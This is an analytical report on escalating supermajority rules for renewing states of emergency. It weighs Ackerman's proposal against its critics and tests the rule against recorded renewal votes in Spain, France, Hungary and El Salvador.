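Supporters of strict rules can accept that governments will sometimes switch to ordinary statutes and still think the rules worthwhile. A government that relies on an ordinary statute usually gives up the power to derogate from rights. Courts can review its actions under the normal constitution, and the legislature can amend the statute at any time. Houlihan and Underwood consider keeping these checks the main advantage of using ordinary statutes. If a demanding vote leads a government to manage with narrower powers, the rule has partly achieved its purpose.

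Ginsburg and Versteeg's findings give this reply some support. In many countries, courts insisted on proper procedure and weighed restrictions against rights, and legislatures and local governments pushed back. Israel's Supreme Court, for instance, ruled that the government needed legislation before it could use mobile phone data to trace infected people. But courts played a part in the pandemic response in only 51 per cent of democracies and 27 per cent of other countries, according to figures that Houlihan and Underwood cite. Bjørnskov and Voigt are less impressed by the volume of litigation. Dozens of lawsuits in a country may be a sign of active courts or of a government that keeps overstepping its powers.

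This evidence may also apply less well to security crises. Ginsburg and Versteeg argue that a pandemic restrains the executive more than a security crisis does, because it moves slowly, the relevant information is widely dispersed, and the central government needs local authorities to carry out its measures. After a terrorist attack, the government may hold most of the information. Ackerman designed his rule for that situation, in which ordinary checks may work less well.

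The data on journalists give less support to the view that rights are better protected when governments stay outside the emergency clause. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) counted 132 repressive events in 162 countries, such as arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such steps than governments that had not, although the study covers only a few months and one kind of right.

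Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *Emergencies* that basic human rights suffered more in natural disasters where it was easier to call an emergency. This is more favourable to strict clauses, because if governments had simply inflicted the same harm by other routes, the difficulty of calling an emergency should have made little difference. But the finding is an association, and countries with strict clauses might have respected rights without them.

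Whether a switch is harmful depends mainly on what the new powers allow and who can stop their use. If a government moves from a state of emergency to a health statute and loses the power to detain people without trial, citizens gain some protection in exchange for losing the vote on renewal. If it keeps the same curfew and the same power to close businesses, they lose the vote and gain only the chance of a stricter court ruling. That chance is worth much less if the ruling arrives after the measure has expired, as often happened in South Africa.

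A government's choice of alternative power can also show whether it is evading checks. Nepal had a 2017 disaster law that fitted its new federal structure, but the government invoked an infectious disease law from 1964, before the country became federal. That choice removed a check unrelated to the emergency clause. South Korea, by contrast, had written detailed epidemic laws after earlier outbreaks and did not need to declare an emergency. A government that uses a law for the purpose its legislature intended is not evading much legislative control, even if it also avoids a vote.

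Whether the new powers have an end date, and whether anyone outside the government must agree to extend them, probably matters more than the government's motive and is easier to judge. France's 2017 law is a mixed case. A judge must now approve a search of someone's home, which the emergency rules did not require, but the power to search no longer expires.

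## Can a minority block powers that are still needed?

A government that follows the renewal rule may lose powers that it still needs. If renewal requires 80 per cent of a 100-member chamber, 21 members can end an emergency even when the other 79 believe that the danger is as great as ever. The 21 do not have to give a reason, and they may be wrong about the danger. A court could check the vote count, but not whether the country had become safe.

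### Conviction, party advantage and price

Some of the 21 will vote no because they think the danger has passed or the powers are doing more harm than good. The rule is meant to let them block renewal, though they may be mistaken. Others may want to deny a popular president a success, or to free their own party from restrictions. Ackerman's ban on censorship is partly meant to remove the motive of freeing one's party. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, by the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge (2004), mocks the ban as protecting free speech in order to prolong emergencies.

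A member can also sell a vote. In the earlier example of a 400-seat chamber, suppose the government has 230 seats and three opposition parties vote as blocs: A with 20, B with 60 and C with 90. Supporting a renewal would annoy some of each party's voters, so each party wants money for its own regions in return. A would accept as little as 2 million, B 10 million and C 15 million. The government would pay up to 100 million to keep the emergency in force.

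| Threshold | Opposition votes needed | Who can supply them | Likely price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | A, B or C | At most 10 million, to A |
| 70% | 50 | B or C | At most 15 million, to B |
| 80% | 90 | Only C | Up to 100 million, to C |

At 60 per cent, A cannot ask for more than 10 million, because the government would turn to B. At 70 per cent, A has too few votes to help, but B and C still compete. At 80 per cent, A and B together are ten votes short, so the government needs C, which can ask for almost everything the renewal is worth to the government.

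The government must concede much more when one party's votes become indispensable, which depends on how the seats are divided among the parties. If ten of C's seats had gone to A, then A and B could supply the 90 votes, and no single party could block renewal by holding out. Where members bargain individually, as they often do in the US Congress, the pivotal legislator is the last one whose vote the government needs. This is the 10th most willing opposition member at a 60 per cent threshold and the 90th at 80 per cent, and the 90th will probably want much more in return.

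The rule's supporters hope for some concessions, such as a shorter curfew or the release of documents. Concessions unrelated to the emergency, such as money for a road, are harder to defend. But governments also make such deals without a supermajority rule. Spain's minority government bargained with smaller parties over renewals of its COVID-19 emergency in 2020, when renewal needed only an ordinary majority.

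C's threat also has to be believable. If C's leaders thought the emergency powers were vital, they would be bluffing, and the government could refuse their demands. But the government cannot be sure they are bluffing, and if it wrongly assumes they are, the powers lapse.

### Cole on long dangers

Cole (2004) makes the most direct attack on the minority veto in *The Priority of Morality*. He grants that a rising majority requirement might well end emergencies on time, but argues that a country should not bind itself in advance to the wishes of a 21 per cent minority. He says this makes sense only if terrorist threats are short-lived, and Ackerman gives no grounds for assuming that they are.

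Suppose a campaign of attacks justifies emergency powers for two years. Under Ackerman's calendar, the government would have to win nine votes that each require 80 per cent support. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of winning each vote, it would win all nine only 39 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because members who vote yes in July will mostly vote yes in September. Still, repeated votes give a minority many chances to end a justified emergency, and it needs to succeed only once.

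Ackerman also expects the threat to last, but in *This Is Not a War* he bases his argument on the confusion just after an attack, which should clear within months. This is a reasonable answer for detention on weak evidence, but it works less well for the border controls and restricted reservoirs he would include in the same package, because those could be as useful in the tenth month as in the first. Cole's objection becomes stronger as a country adds more such powers to the package.

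Most of Cole's essay, however, is about detention, and his objections would apply under any voting rule. He thinks it is wrong to lock up harmless people to calm a frightened public. By January 2004 the US government had detained more than 5,000 foreign nationals in its anti-terrorism programmes. It had charged three with terrorism-related crimes. Juries had acquitted two of them on the terrorism charges, and the third person's conviction was in doubt because prosecutors had not disclosed evidence that their main witness had lied. Cole adds that most detentions would probably happen in the first weeks, before the required majority began to rise.

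Ackerman replies with a thought experiment in which a new virus escapes from a military laboratory in New Mexico. No test can detect it for 60 days, and each person living nearby is unlikely to have caught it, but a single carrier could start an epidemic. He argues that if the state may quarantine these neighbours for 60 days, with decent treatment and compensation, it may also detain suspects who are individually unlikely to be terrorists. He accepts that abuse of the suspects would be harder to prevent, because they would attract hatred rather than sympathy.

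The comparison holds only if the detentions make a second attack much less likely, and Cole's figures give good reason to doubt that. But a country that agreed with Cole could leave preventive detention out of its emergency law and still require rising majorities to renew its other emergency powers.

### Tribe and Gudridge on too much agreement

Cole worries that the rising majority will give a minority too much power, but Tribe and Gudridge's main objection is almost the opposite, that the minority will give in. They draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions. Outnumbered people may drop their doubts because they assume the others know something, or to protect their reputations. Groups that mostly agree also tend to move towards a more extreme version of their shared view. Repeated discussion and supermajority requirements may both strengthen these effects, so each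 renewal vote could bring more of the undecided into the majority. Tribe and Gudridge admit that nobody can know beforehand whether this would happen.

Ackerman answers that Sunstein's evidence comes from juries, whose members are new to making decisions in a closed room. Experienced politicians, he argues, hear competing arguments all day, and if they pander to public feeling, they do so deliberately. He also points out that the US Constitution requires two-thirds of each house to override a presidential veto. If supermajority rules produced waves of agreement, this rule should make overrides more likely, which he says nobody believes.

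The veto example is a good answer to the claim that the threshold itself creates agreement. The point about experience is weaker, because a politician who chooses to pander is protecting a reputation, which is one of the mechanisms that Tribe and Gudridge describe. Ackerman makes a stronger argument when he uses Sunstein's research on fear to support his own case. Frightened people tend to focus on how terrible an attack would be and neglect how likely it is. Many legislators will follow them, he argues, and a rising majority requirement allows a few with steadier nerves or calmer constituents to resist.

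One of Tribe and Gudridge's two smaller objections to the rule is that terrorists could read the statute and work out how long to wait for the powers to end. Ackerman replies that they would learn the majority required but not the date, and that terrorist commanders rarely plan around their enemy's laws. His claim about the date fits poorly with his prediction, in the same essay, that emergencies will usually end within six or eight months. But a fixed limit like Poland's would help terrorists more, and only an open-ended emergency would give them no idea when the powers would end.

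The other objection is that a president who won a majority but missed the threshold might keep using the emergency powers, arguing that the US Constitution does not let Congress require more than a majority. Ackerman relies on the courts to stop him. In a frightened country, it would be hard for judges to side with perhaps 21 senators against 79 and a popular president.

The rest of Tribe and Gudridge's case is against emergency regimes as such. They think the best protection against terrorism is probably dull work, such as translating and comparing intelligence, which has to go on all year. If extra surveillance prevents attacks, the government needs it the day before an attack more than the day after. They therefore consider an emergency regime "broad where it needs to be narrow" and too short. They also doubt that politicians could tell grieving families that a shopping mall attack that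 killed a dozen people was not serious enough for an emergency. If large attacks came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time in a state of emergency.

They also do not believe that a legal boundary can contain the public reaction. After the September 2001 attacks, a federal court in Illinois cited them in upholding a county law library's refusal to admit a man who had no photo identification with his current address. Ackerman replies that this happened in a country without his framework, so it cannot show that his framework would make matters worse.

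These criticisms would apply equally to an emergency that needed a simple majority at every renewal. If they are right, the minority veto is also less worrying, because a country that relies mainly on narrow, permanent powers would lose relatively little if 21 senators ended the broad, temporary ones in month eight.

### Posner and Vermeule on deference

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would also object to the veto, because they think judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. They argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the executive knows more and can act quickly and in secret. Critics of deference often argue that frightened governments make bad decisions and that each emergency leaves rights permanently weaker. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also make officials attend to a danger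 they had neglected, and they find no convincing mechanism that would permanently weaken rights.

They argue mainly against judicial review, and they would resist many checks on the executive besides a rising majority. But their argument is an especially serious problem for this rule, which gives the executive less deference the longer the emergency lasts. Vermeule has also argued that Ackerman's proposal defeats itself, because it relies on the same politicians whose behaviour makes it necessary.

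The argument for deferring to the executive is strongest in the first weeks of an emergency. Ackerman mostly accepts it for that period, letting the executive act alone for a week or two and then requiring only a simple majority. By month six, the need for speed is a poor reason to avoid a vote, because the government has had half a year to make its case to the opposition. The need for secrecy is a better reason, and opposition-led oversight committees would address it only if the executive gave them the documents. Posner and Vermeule's evidence on lasting damage comes mostly from American history, but Israel's yearly renewals and Sri Lanka's monthly ones suggest that emergencies can persist by habit, even if rights recover once they end.

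### Would a minority dare to use the veto?

Voters might punish a party that ended an emergency shortly before another attack. Cole observes that politicians suffer more politically for an attack that happens while they are in office than for violating the rights of innocent people, especially when the victims are foreigners and the violations are secret. A party that blocked a renewal to win a road project or press coverage would be taking a serious risk.

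This answers the fear of opportunism well, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the rule would work. If legislators are too afraid of blame to end emergency powers that are still needed, many will also be too afraid to end powers that are not, because they cannot be certain whether the powers are needed. Ackerman does not claim to know how they would behave. He writes that no institution will save the country in the long run if a significant minority of Americans will not support politicians who stand up for civil liberties.

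The threat of punishment by voters also varies between parties. A regional party whose voters live under the curfews might gain votes by ending them, even if the rest of the country was furious.

Another reply is that small minorities cannot end an emergency when the danger is most obvious. In the calendar that starts with an attack on 1 January, ending the emergency before May takes at least 41 votes in a chamber of 100, and a group of 21 has to wait until July. South Africa's rule gives similar protection at the start, but Kenya's does not.

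The state keeps its ordinary powers when an emergency lapses. The police can still arrest people on ordinary evidence and apply for warrants. Tribe and Gudridge note that even without a declared emergency, the US government can ground flights, barricade streets and stop every car when the danger is immediate. If the agencies have found good evidence against a detainee, they can keep holding him under the criminal law. The state loses the power to detain new suspects on weak evidence, impose curfews, set up checkpoints and use its other emergency powers.

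How much a blocked renewal matters depends on what ordinary law allows. To stop presidents from evading the limits by relying on other powers, Ackerman would have Congress cut back existing laws, such as those on immigrants and "material witnesses" (people whom the state may hold to secure their testimony), until they gave the executive significantly less power than an emergency would. This causes a problem because the government would then have less power under ordinary law if a minority blocked renewal while emergency powers were still needed.

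If Congress did this, a lapse would restrict the government much more. A mistaken minority can do more harm the more fully a country closes off the alternatives to its emergency clause. Where alternatives remain open, the government will use them if a minority blocks renewal.

### Which status quo should the rule favour?

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, always gives a result (counting a tie as one) and lets any change of vote break a tie. Supermajority rules don't treat the options alike. A threshold of 60 per cent of votes cast requires three yes votes for every two noes, and a threshold of 80 per cent requires four for every no.

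The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules give more weight to the judgement of people who prefer existing arrangements, and so tend to protect those who already benefit from them. She prefers majority rule with added devices such as delays, which give people time to reconsider.

Constitutions nevertheless favour one side in some decisions by requiring more than a simple majority. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* notes that the United States requires a two-thirds vote to convict an impeached official, expel a member of Congress or override a veto. Ackerman relies on the veto override, and on Alexander Hamilton's argument that mistaken views are less likely to win over two-thirds of both houses than a bare majority. A higher threshold does make mistaken action less likely, but it also makes a legislature more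 likely to fail to act when it should.

A bias in favour of one side therefore makes sense when one mistake is worse than the other. Let *a* be the harm of continuing a needless emergency for two months and *b* the harm of ending one that is still needed. A legislator who puts the chance that it is still needed at *p* should vote to renew if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, which is the same as *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

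If ending a necessary emergency is four times as harmful as continuing a needless one, a legislator should vote to renew whenever she thinks the chance that the emergency is still needed is above 20 per cent. If the reverse is true, she should renew only above 80 per cent. These percentages are degrees of confidence, not shares of the vote, so they don't directly give the right voting threshold. But they suggest that a steeply rising supermajority requirement suits a country whose governments have used emergencies to jail their opponents much better than one where a lapse could let thousands of people die.

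It is also somewhat unclear which arrangement counts as the status quo. Eight months into an emergency, people have organised their lives around the checkpoints and the curfew, so a rule that protected existing arrangements would make the emergency hard to end. A rising majority requirement protects ordinary law instead, and the usual justification is that the country chose that law in calmer times, for everyone. This is persuasive where ordinary law protects people well, but a minority that ends the emergency restores much less freedom if the government has already moved its harshest powers into permanent statutes.

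Delay, which Schwartzberg prefers, works best when legislators might change their minds. In a parliamentary system, a disciplined government will usually have the same 230 votes after any delay, which is a reason for a threshold it cannot reach alone. A 60 per cent threshold is already high enough for that. Raising it to 80 per cent requires support from more of the opposition, but it also lets smaller groups block renewal, and in the bargaining example it gives one party almost complete control over the terms of renewal.

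The 80 per cent step looks riskier still because letting a necessary emergency lapse is harder to correct than renewing one needlessly. After a needless renewal, the legislature gets another chance to end the emergency two months later, although detainees never get that time back. If a necessary emergency lapses at the 80 per cent step, the anti-evasion rule in Ackerman's footnote requires 80 per cent for a new declaration during the next two months. In a 100-member legislature, the same 21 members who wrongly blocked renewal could therefore block the new declaration too.

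## What would the rule have done to past emergencies?

Ackerman's thresholds would probably have ended Spain's first COVID-19 emergency three to six weeks early, unless parliament's first approval had lasted three months instead of two. In France, the emergency after the 2015 attacks would have failed a renewal vote in May 2016, though by only one vote on the most lenient way of counting. These calculations, made for this report, compare recorded votes with thresholds that neither country applied. They show how much support each government had on the day, but members might have voted differently if the thresholds had been in force.

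Ackerman's rule would raise the threshold every two months, but Spain renewed its emergency about every two weeks, and France renewed its own for up to seven months at a time. The tables below therefore apply his steps in two ways. One raises the threshold at each renewal, however long the renewal lasts. The other raises it every two months, so several short renewals can face the same threshold. As before, abstentions do not count as votes cast.

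### Spain's six renewals

Spain declared a state of alarm, the mildest of its three emergency levels, on 14 March 2020. An ordinary majority could renew it. The counts come from the official records of the Congreso de los Diputados (2020), the lower house of parliament.

| Vote in 2020 | For | Against | Abstained | Share of 350 seats | Share of votes cast | Step by renewal | Step by calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
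| 25 March | 321 | 0 | 28 | 91.7% | 100% | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| 9 April | 270 | 54 | 25 | 77.1% | 83.3% | 60% | More than 50% |
| 22 April | 269 | 60 | 16 | 76.9% | 81.8% | 70% | More than 50% |
| 6 May | 178 | 75 | 97 | 50.9% | 70.4% | 80% | More than 50% |
| 20 May | 177 | 162 | 11 | 50.6% | 52.2% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 June | 177 | 155 | 18 | 50.6% | 53.3% | 80% | 60% |

If the threshold had risen at each renewal, Spain's first three votes would have passed and the fourth would have failed, whether the rule counted all members or only votes cast. In the fourth vote, on 6 May, the government won 178 votes, but it would have needed 280 under a rule that counted all 350 members. The emergency would have lapsed on 10 May, six weeks before it actually ended. *Resolución de 25 de marzo de 2020, del Congreso de los Diputados* (2020), a notice in the official gazette (BOE), gives the end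 date as 21 June.

If the first approval had lasted two months, the 60 per cent requirement would not have applied until some point between 21 and 28 May, depending on whether the executive could first act alone for one week or two. The government had 177 votes at that point and would have needed 210, so the emergency would have ended about a month earlier than it did. With a three-month approval, the requirement would not have applied until between 21 and 28 June, after the emergency had ended.

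Whether Ackerman's rule would have made any difference in Spain depends on a detail he left open. Under the three-month version, the government would have faced one vote, in March, when nobody opposed it, instead of the six it actually faced. Spain's short terms gave the opposition more chances to object in the first three months than that version would have, even though the threshold never rose.

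Spain is also weak evidence that a rising majority works better than a flat one. Support fell from 269 votes at the third renewal to 178 at the fourth, so any fixed threshold from 179 to 269 votes, including 60 per cent or two-thirds of all members, would have ended the emergency at the fourth renewal.

Attendance barely affected the Spanish results, because members could vote remotely. On 6 May, 304 did so and 46 voted in the chamber, so all 350 members voted. This removes one of the main worries about basing the threshold on all members during an epidemic, at least where parliament is equipped for remote voting.

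### Who could have blocked the fourth renewal?

The conservative People's Party (PP), the main opposition party, voted for the third renewal, according to MiraCorredor's *El confinamiento durará al menos hasta el 10 de mayo*. It abstained on the fourth, which explains most of the fall in support. By the fifth vote, two weeks later, most of the abstainers had become opponents. Abstentions fell by 86 and votes against rose by 87, while votes in favour changed by only one. Support therefore barely changed between the fourth and fifth votes if the rule counts all members, but it fell from 70 to 52 per cent if the rule counts only votes cast.

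At a 60 or 70 per cent threshold, the PP's abstention on 6 May would have allowed the government to renew the emergency if the rule counted only votes cast. An opposition boycott would have the same effect. If the rule counted all members, the abstention would have ended the emergency.

At 80 per cent, the renewal would have failed even if the PP had voted yes. The government's 178 votes and all 97 abstentions add up to 275, five short of the 280 needed. The 75 members who voted against would have been enough to block the renewal, since that required only 71. They came mainly from Vox, on the far right, and from two Catalan separatist parties, Esquerra Republicana (ERC) and Junts per Catalunya. These parties agreed on very little else.

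In Spain, the minority veto would have belonged to parties at opposite ends of national politics, while most of the chamber either supported the emergency or was willing to let it continue. This is less attractive than Ackerman's picture, in which calm legislators resist a frightened majority. The government might have won the missing five votes by bargaining, since ERC supported a later emergency, but it would have needed the PP as well.

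### What did the smaller parties get?

The government reached last-minute agreements with the liberal party Ciudadanos and the Basque Nationalist Party (PNV) before the fourth vote, according to La Marea's *El Congreso amplía el estado de alarma tras la negociación con Ciudadanos* (2020). It had good reason to want both parties' support, because if all the abstainers had voted against, the renewal would have passed by only 178 to 172.

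The PNV made the clearest gain. Parties could propose changes to the terms of each renewal, and across all six sittings the chamber accepted only two, both from the PNV, at the first and fourth renewals. It rejected Ciudadanos's proposals on the day that the party helped to pass the fourth renewal, so anything Ciudadanos gained from its agreement was outside the renewal's terms.

Regional parties also wanted power back from Madrid. On 22 April the Basque party EH Bildu asked in the Congreso de los Diputados whether the government would end its central command as soon as the emergency was over. By the sixth renewal, regions in the last phase of reopening could take on most of the responsibility themselves, according to MiraCorredor's *El presidente del Gobierno ha anunciado un nuevo decreto-ley*. This looks like a concession closely connected with the emergency, though the government might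 have handed back control anyway as infections fell.

On 3 May, three days before the fourth vote, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez also announced a 16 billion euro fund for the regions, which they would not have to repay. A month later he told the Congreso de los Diputados that the government was still negotiating the fund with the parliamentary groups. Of the total, 10 billion was meant to cover health spending, so it would be unfair to call the whole fund a price for votes. But the government was negotiating regional money and emergency powers with the same parties at the same time, and it needed only an ordinary majority. At 60 per cent it would have needed another 32 votes on 6 May, and it would probably have had to offer more to get them.

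The government also had a way to discourage members from voting no. Sánchez told the Congreso de los Diputados on 6 May that help with rent, electricity and gas operated "under the umbrella" of the state of alarm, and that millions of people needed it. A member who wanted to end the restrictions on movement could therefore be accused of cutting off someone's electricity. Ackerman's single vote on the whole package would leave this tactic available, and a government facing a higher threshold would have more reason to use it.

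### One vote for six months

Spain declared another state of alarm on 25 October 2020. Four days later Congress renewed it by 194 votes to 53, with 99 abstentions (Spain in English, 2020). This time a single renewal lasted until 9 May 2021 (BOE, *Resolución de 29 de octubre de 2020, del Congreso de los Diputados*, 2020).

If the threshold depended only on the number of renewals, this emergency would have passed, because it was renewed once and 194 votes are more than half of 350. Under Ackerman's calendar, with a two-month first approval, the government would have needed 210 votes by about the start of January, 245 by March and 280 by May. It was 16 votes short of the first threshold. If the thresholds were measured against votes cast, its 78.5 per cent would have met all but the last.

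The government had gone from facing six votes in three months to facing one vote in six months. Raising the required majority with each renewal would give governments a much stronger motive to ask for long terms, so a rule that counts renewals also has to limit their length.

### France's empty chamber

France's emergency began on 14 November 2015, and its first renewal lasted three months. Two votes in the National Assembly, the lower house, show how much the result depends on attendance. The counts come from the Assembly's *Articles, amendements et annexes* (2016) and *Scrutin public no 1362*.

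| | Third renewal, 19 May 2016 | Fifth renewal, 13 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 46 | 288 |
| Against | 20 | 32 |
| Abstained | 2 | 5 |
| Share of votes cast | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| Share of all 577 seats | 8.0% | 49.9% |
| Step by renewal | 70% | 80% |
| Step by calendar | 80% | 80% |

The fifth renewal would easily have met Ackerman's highest threshold if it were a share of votes cast, but would have fallen 174 votes short of the 462 needed if it were a share of all members.

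The third renewal fails on either count, but on votes cast it falls only one vote short. The 70 per cent step requires 47 of the 66 votes cast, and the government had 46. One Socialist deputy, Jean-Michel Clément, voted against the renewal but afterwards said he had meant to vote for it. His vote would have made the result 47 to 19, or 71 per cent. A two-year national emergency could have depended on one deputy's mistake on a day when very few members attended. The rule is stricter here if its steps follow the calendar, because the renewal took effect more than six months after the declaration. The 80 per cent step would then apply, and the government would have needed 53 of the 66 votes.

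In December, the government won 288 votes, one short of the lowest threshold, which is 289 if all 577 seats are counted. But five seats were vacant, and 288 was a majority of the 572 sitting members. Three deputies who had voted against also said that they had meant to vote for, including Édouard Philippe, who became prime minister the following May. Their votes would have brought the total to 291.

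These figures are a poor measure of how many deputies supported the emergency in May. Only 29 of the Socialist group's 286 members and 12 of the 196 conservative Republicans voted for the renewal. Deputies could stay away because the government needed only more votes for than against. If it had needed 404 votes (70 per cent of all seats), the party whips would have made sure their members attended.

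They would probably have succeeded. In December the Socialists and the Republicans together held 487 seats, 25 more than Ackerman's top step requires. Members who doubted the emergency would have needed 111 of the 572 sitting deputies to block it. Only 37 voted against or abstained, so about three in ten of the 247 who took no part would have had to join them. Some might have, but France's two main parties could have renewed the emergency indefinitely as long as they agreed and kept their members in line. (In El Salvador, one party and its allies have been enough.)

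The Senate would also have had to approve each renewal, so these two Assembly votes are only a partial test of the rule. They cannot show whether France would have passed every other step.

### Would an earlier end have been better?

The rule would have ended Spain's state of alarm on 10 May 2020. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told Congress on 6 May that lifting it then would be "a great absolute error". Infections had been growing by around 22 per cent when the emergency began and by 4 per cent in early April, and he credited the restrictions with the slowdown. But by 6 May the police had also proposed some 770,000 fines and arrested almost 7,000 people for breaking the rules. We can't tell from the end date alone whether infections would have risen again, or how many people would have stayed at home voluntarily.

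A lapse might also have changed less than it seems. The government announced an ordinary decree-law to govern the "new normality" from 21 June. If it had faced certain defeat in May, it would surely have tried to issue a similar one sooner. Some restrictions would have continued under other laws, but others would have lost their legal basis.

In France, a lapse in late May 2016 would have come about seven weeks before a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice on 14 July, killing 86 people. The emergency was actually in force that day and did not prevent the attack, but if a minority had just ended it, voters might have blamed the lapse. Under the rule in Ackerman's footnote, the government would still have needed 80 per cent for a new declaration in mid-July. The two main parties together had enough seats, so the higher threshold would probably have caused little or no delay in the response.

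### Does support shrink as panic fades?

Spain seems at first to support Ackerman. Votes for renewal fell from 321 to 177 in ten weeks, and the PP behaved much like the cautious legislators he describes, voting yes while the danger was greatest and withdrawing its backing once the danger had eased.

The timing fits less well. Sánchez told the Congreso de los Diputados on 9 April that infections had already passed their peak, yet the government won 270 votes that day and 269 two weeks later. Support then fell sharply over the next two weeks, mostly because one party changed its position. On 6 May nearly every party complained that Sánchez had not kept it informed. Falling fear may have made it safe for the PP to break with the government, but a quarrel over his handling of the crisis seems to explain the timing at least as well. In October the country was in an emergency again, but the government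 won only 194 votes, so renewed danger did not restore the unity of March.

France fits Ackerman's account for the first six months but not after that. In May 2016 the government asked for only two more months and gave up the power to search homes without a judge's approval. Some deputies tried to restore that power but lost by 45 votes to 17. After the Nice attack, the Assemblée nationale's *Prorogation de l'état d'urgence* restored the searches and extended the emergency for six months, though several conservatives wanted a year.

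Although fear had eight months to fade before the Nice attack, the main opposition party then asked for a longer emergency than the government did.

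## What happens when one party already holds the supermajority?

An escalating supermajority requirement restrains a government only while the threshold is higher than the share of seats the government controls. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party holds 54 of the 60 seats, and the legislature has extended a state of exception 57 times. Even an 80 per cent rule could not have stopped the extensions since 2024. Hungary's former governing coalition never had 80 per cent of the seats, but it could meet a two-thirds requirement alone. It could have used the same votes to repeal any stricter requirement.

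### How a modest vote share becomes a supermajority

A party rarely wins two-thirds of the vote, but it can still win two-thirds of the seats in single-member districts, because the leading candidate in each district wins the seat. If a party has 45 per cent of the vote in every district and two rivals split the rest evenly, it wins every seat.

Hungary elects 106 of its 199 members of parliament in single-member districts and 93 from national lists. In 2014 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the Christian Democratic People's Party (KDNP), won about 45 per cent of the list vote. Strict proportionality would have given them about 90 seats, but they won 133, the smallest number that makes two-thirds, because they won 96 of the 106 districts against a divided opposition. Hungarian law also adds to each party's list total the votes that its winning candidates did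 not need. A candidate who wins by 20,000 votes to 15,000 gains the seat and also adds 4,999 votes to the party's list.

Proportional systems give large parties a smaller seat bonus, but a government can change the system. In June 2023, about eight months before an election, El Salvador's legislature cut its own size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a counting method that favours large parties. Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, then won 90 per cent of the seats with about 70 per cent of the vote. An exactly proportional result would have given it 42 seats, six short of an 80 per cent threshold.

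The table compares five election results with Ackerman's three higher steps, counted against all members.

| Governing bloc | Seats | At 60% | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz–KDNP, 2018 | 133 of 199 | 13 to spare | 7 short | 27 short |
| Fidesz–KDNP, 2022 | 135 of 199 | 15 to spare | 5 short | 25 short |
| Tisza (Hungary), 2026 | 141 of 199 | 21 to spare | 1 to spare | 19 short |
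| Nuevas Ideas, 2021 | 56 of 84 | 5 to spare | 3 short | 12 short |
| Nuevas Ideas, 2024 | 54 of 60 | 18 to spare | 12 to spare | 6 to spare |

Any of these blocs could have renewed an emergency alone under a rule that stops at 60 per cent, like South Africa's, and so could the African National Congress before 2019. On paper, Ackerman's highest threshold would have prevented four of the five from doing so. The dominant-party objection therefore applies much more strongly to the rules that countries have adopted than to the thresholds he originally proposed.

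### Hungary's four-fifths vote

Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, lets the government declare a "state of danger" without a vote and then issue decrees that override Acts of Parliament. English-language reports often call this a state of emergency. Under the rules in force in March 2020, the decrees lapsed after 15 days unless the National Assembly authorised the government to extend them.

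Hungary's government declared a state of danger over COVID-19 on 11 March 2020. On 20 March it submitted a bill to keep its decrees in force until the danger ended, with no fixed end date. The Assembly could vote on the bill immediately only if four-fifths of members agreed to depart from its ordinary procedure. The motion to do so failed on 23 March, with 137 votes for and 52 against, according to Portfolio's *Opposition parties block rushed vote on 'Lex Covid'* (2020). If the rule counted only votes cast, the government was 15 votes short. The rule probably did work that way, because the leader of the Fidesz group told opposition members that they could also help by leaving the chamber, which would have reduced the number of votes needed.

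Five opposition parties and four independents voted against, while four members of the far-right party Mi Hazánk sided with the government, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Opposition Votes Against Deviating From House Rules* (2020). The opposition had been open to emergency powers with a time limit. 444's *Rule by decree* (2020) reported that in all-party talks it had offered to support the bill if it expired after 90 days. One party wanted a review every 15 days. Orbán replied that things would certainly be worse in 90 days, and told the opposition, "We will solve this crisis even without you."

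He had the seats to do so. A slower fast-track procedure needed only a two-thirds vote, and the Assembly approved it by 152 to 31. The bill passed on 30 March by 137 to 53. According to PBS's *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* (2020), it needed 133 votes, the same number as the coalition's seats.

This is the closest thing to a real test of Ackerman's top step. The minority used its veto even though the country was frightened and known infections had just had their largest daily rise. It sought the kind of bargain that supporters of the rule hope for, asking for a time limit on the powers rather than money for its regions. But it got nothing, because the 80 per cent threshold delayed the bill by a week and the government then had another route that needed only two-thirds.

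### What the Coronavirus Act allowed

The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020) let the government suspend Acts of Parliament, depart from their provisions and take "other extraordinary measures" by decree. These had to be necessary and proportionate to fighting the epidemic and its harmful effects. The Act also confirmed the decrees issued since 11 March, whose 15-day terms had begun to expire during the week of delay. It stopped all by-elections and referendums until the danger was over.

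Other clauses changed the criminal code. Spreading false or distorted facts that incited unrest could bring up to three years in prison, or up to five if it hindered the response to the virus, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Coronavirus law giving govt extraordinary powers passes*.

The extended decrees lasted until the state of danger ended, and the government decided when that was. The 53 members who had voted against the Act would therefore have no later renewal to block. The Assembly could withdraw its authorisation earlier, but that would take a majority, which those members did not have.

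Section 9 of the Act lists the broad decree power and the ban on by-elections as "cardinal" provisions, which require the votes of two-thirds of the members present. It does not list section 3, which extended the decrees with no end date. On this reading, the two-thirds requirement limited what the government could do, but not for how long. The difference had no practical effect in 2020 because the coalition had enough votes to pass both kinds of provision.

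### The government's defence

Hungary's *Briefing from the Ministry of Justice* (2020) argued that the Act gave the Assembly more power, since members could now revoke the authorisation at any time, as a whole or for a particular measure. Orbán told the opposition, "You can rescind it tomorrow morning if you wish." The briefing also said that the Assembly would go on sitting, the Constitutional Court would remain open, and the moratorium did not affect general elections.

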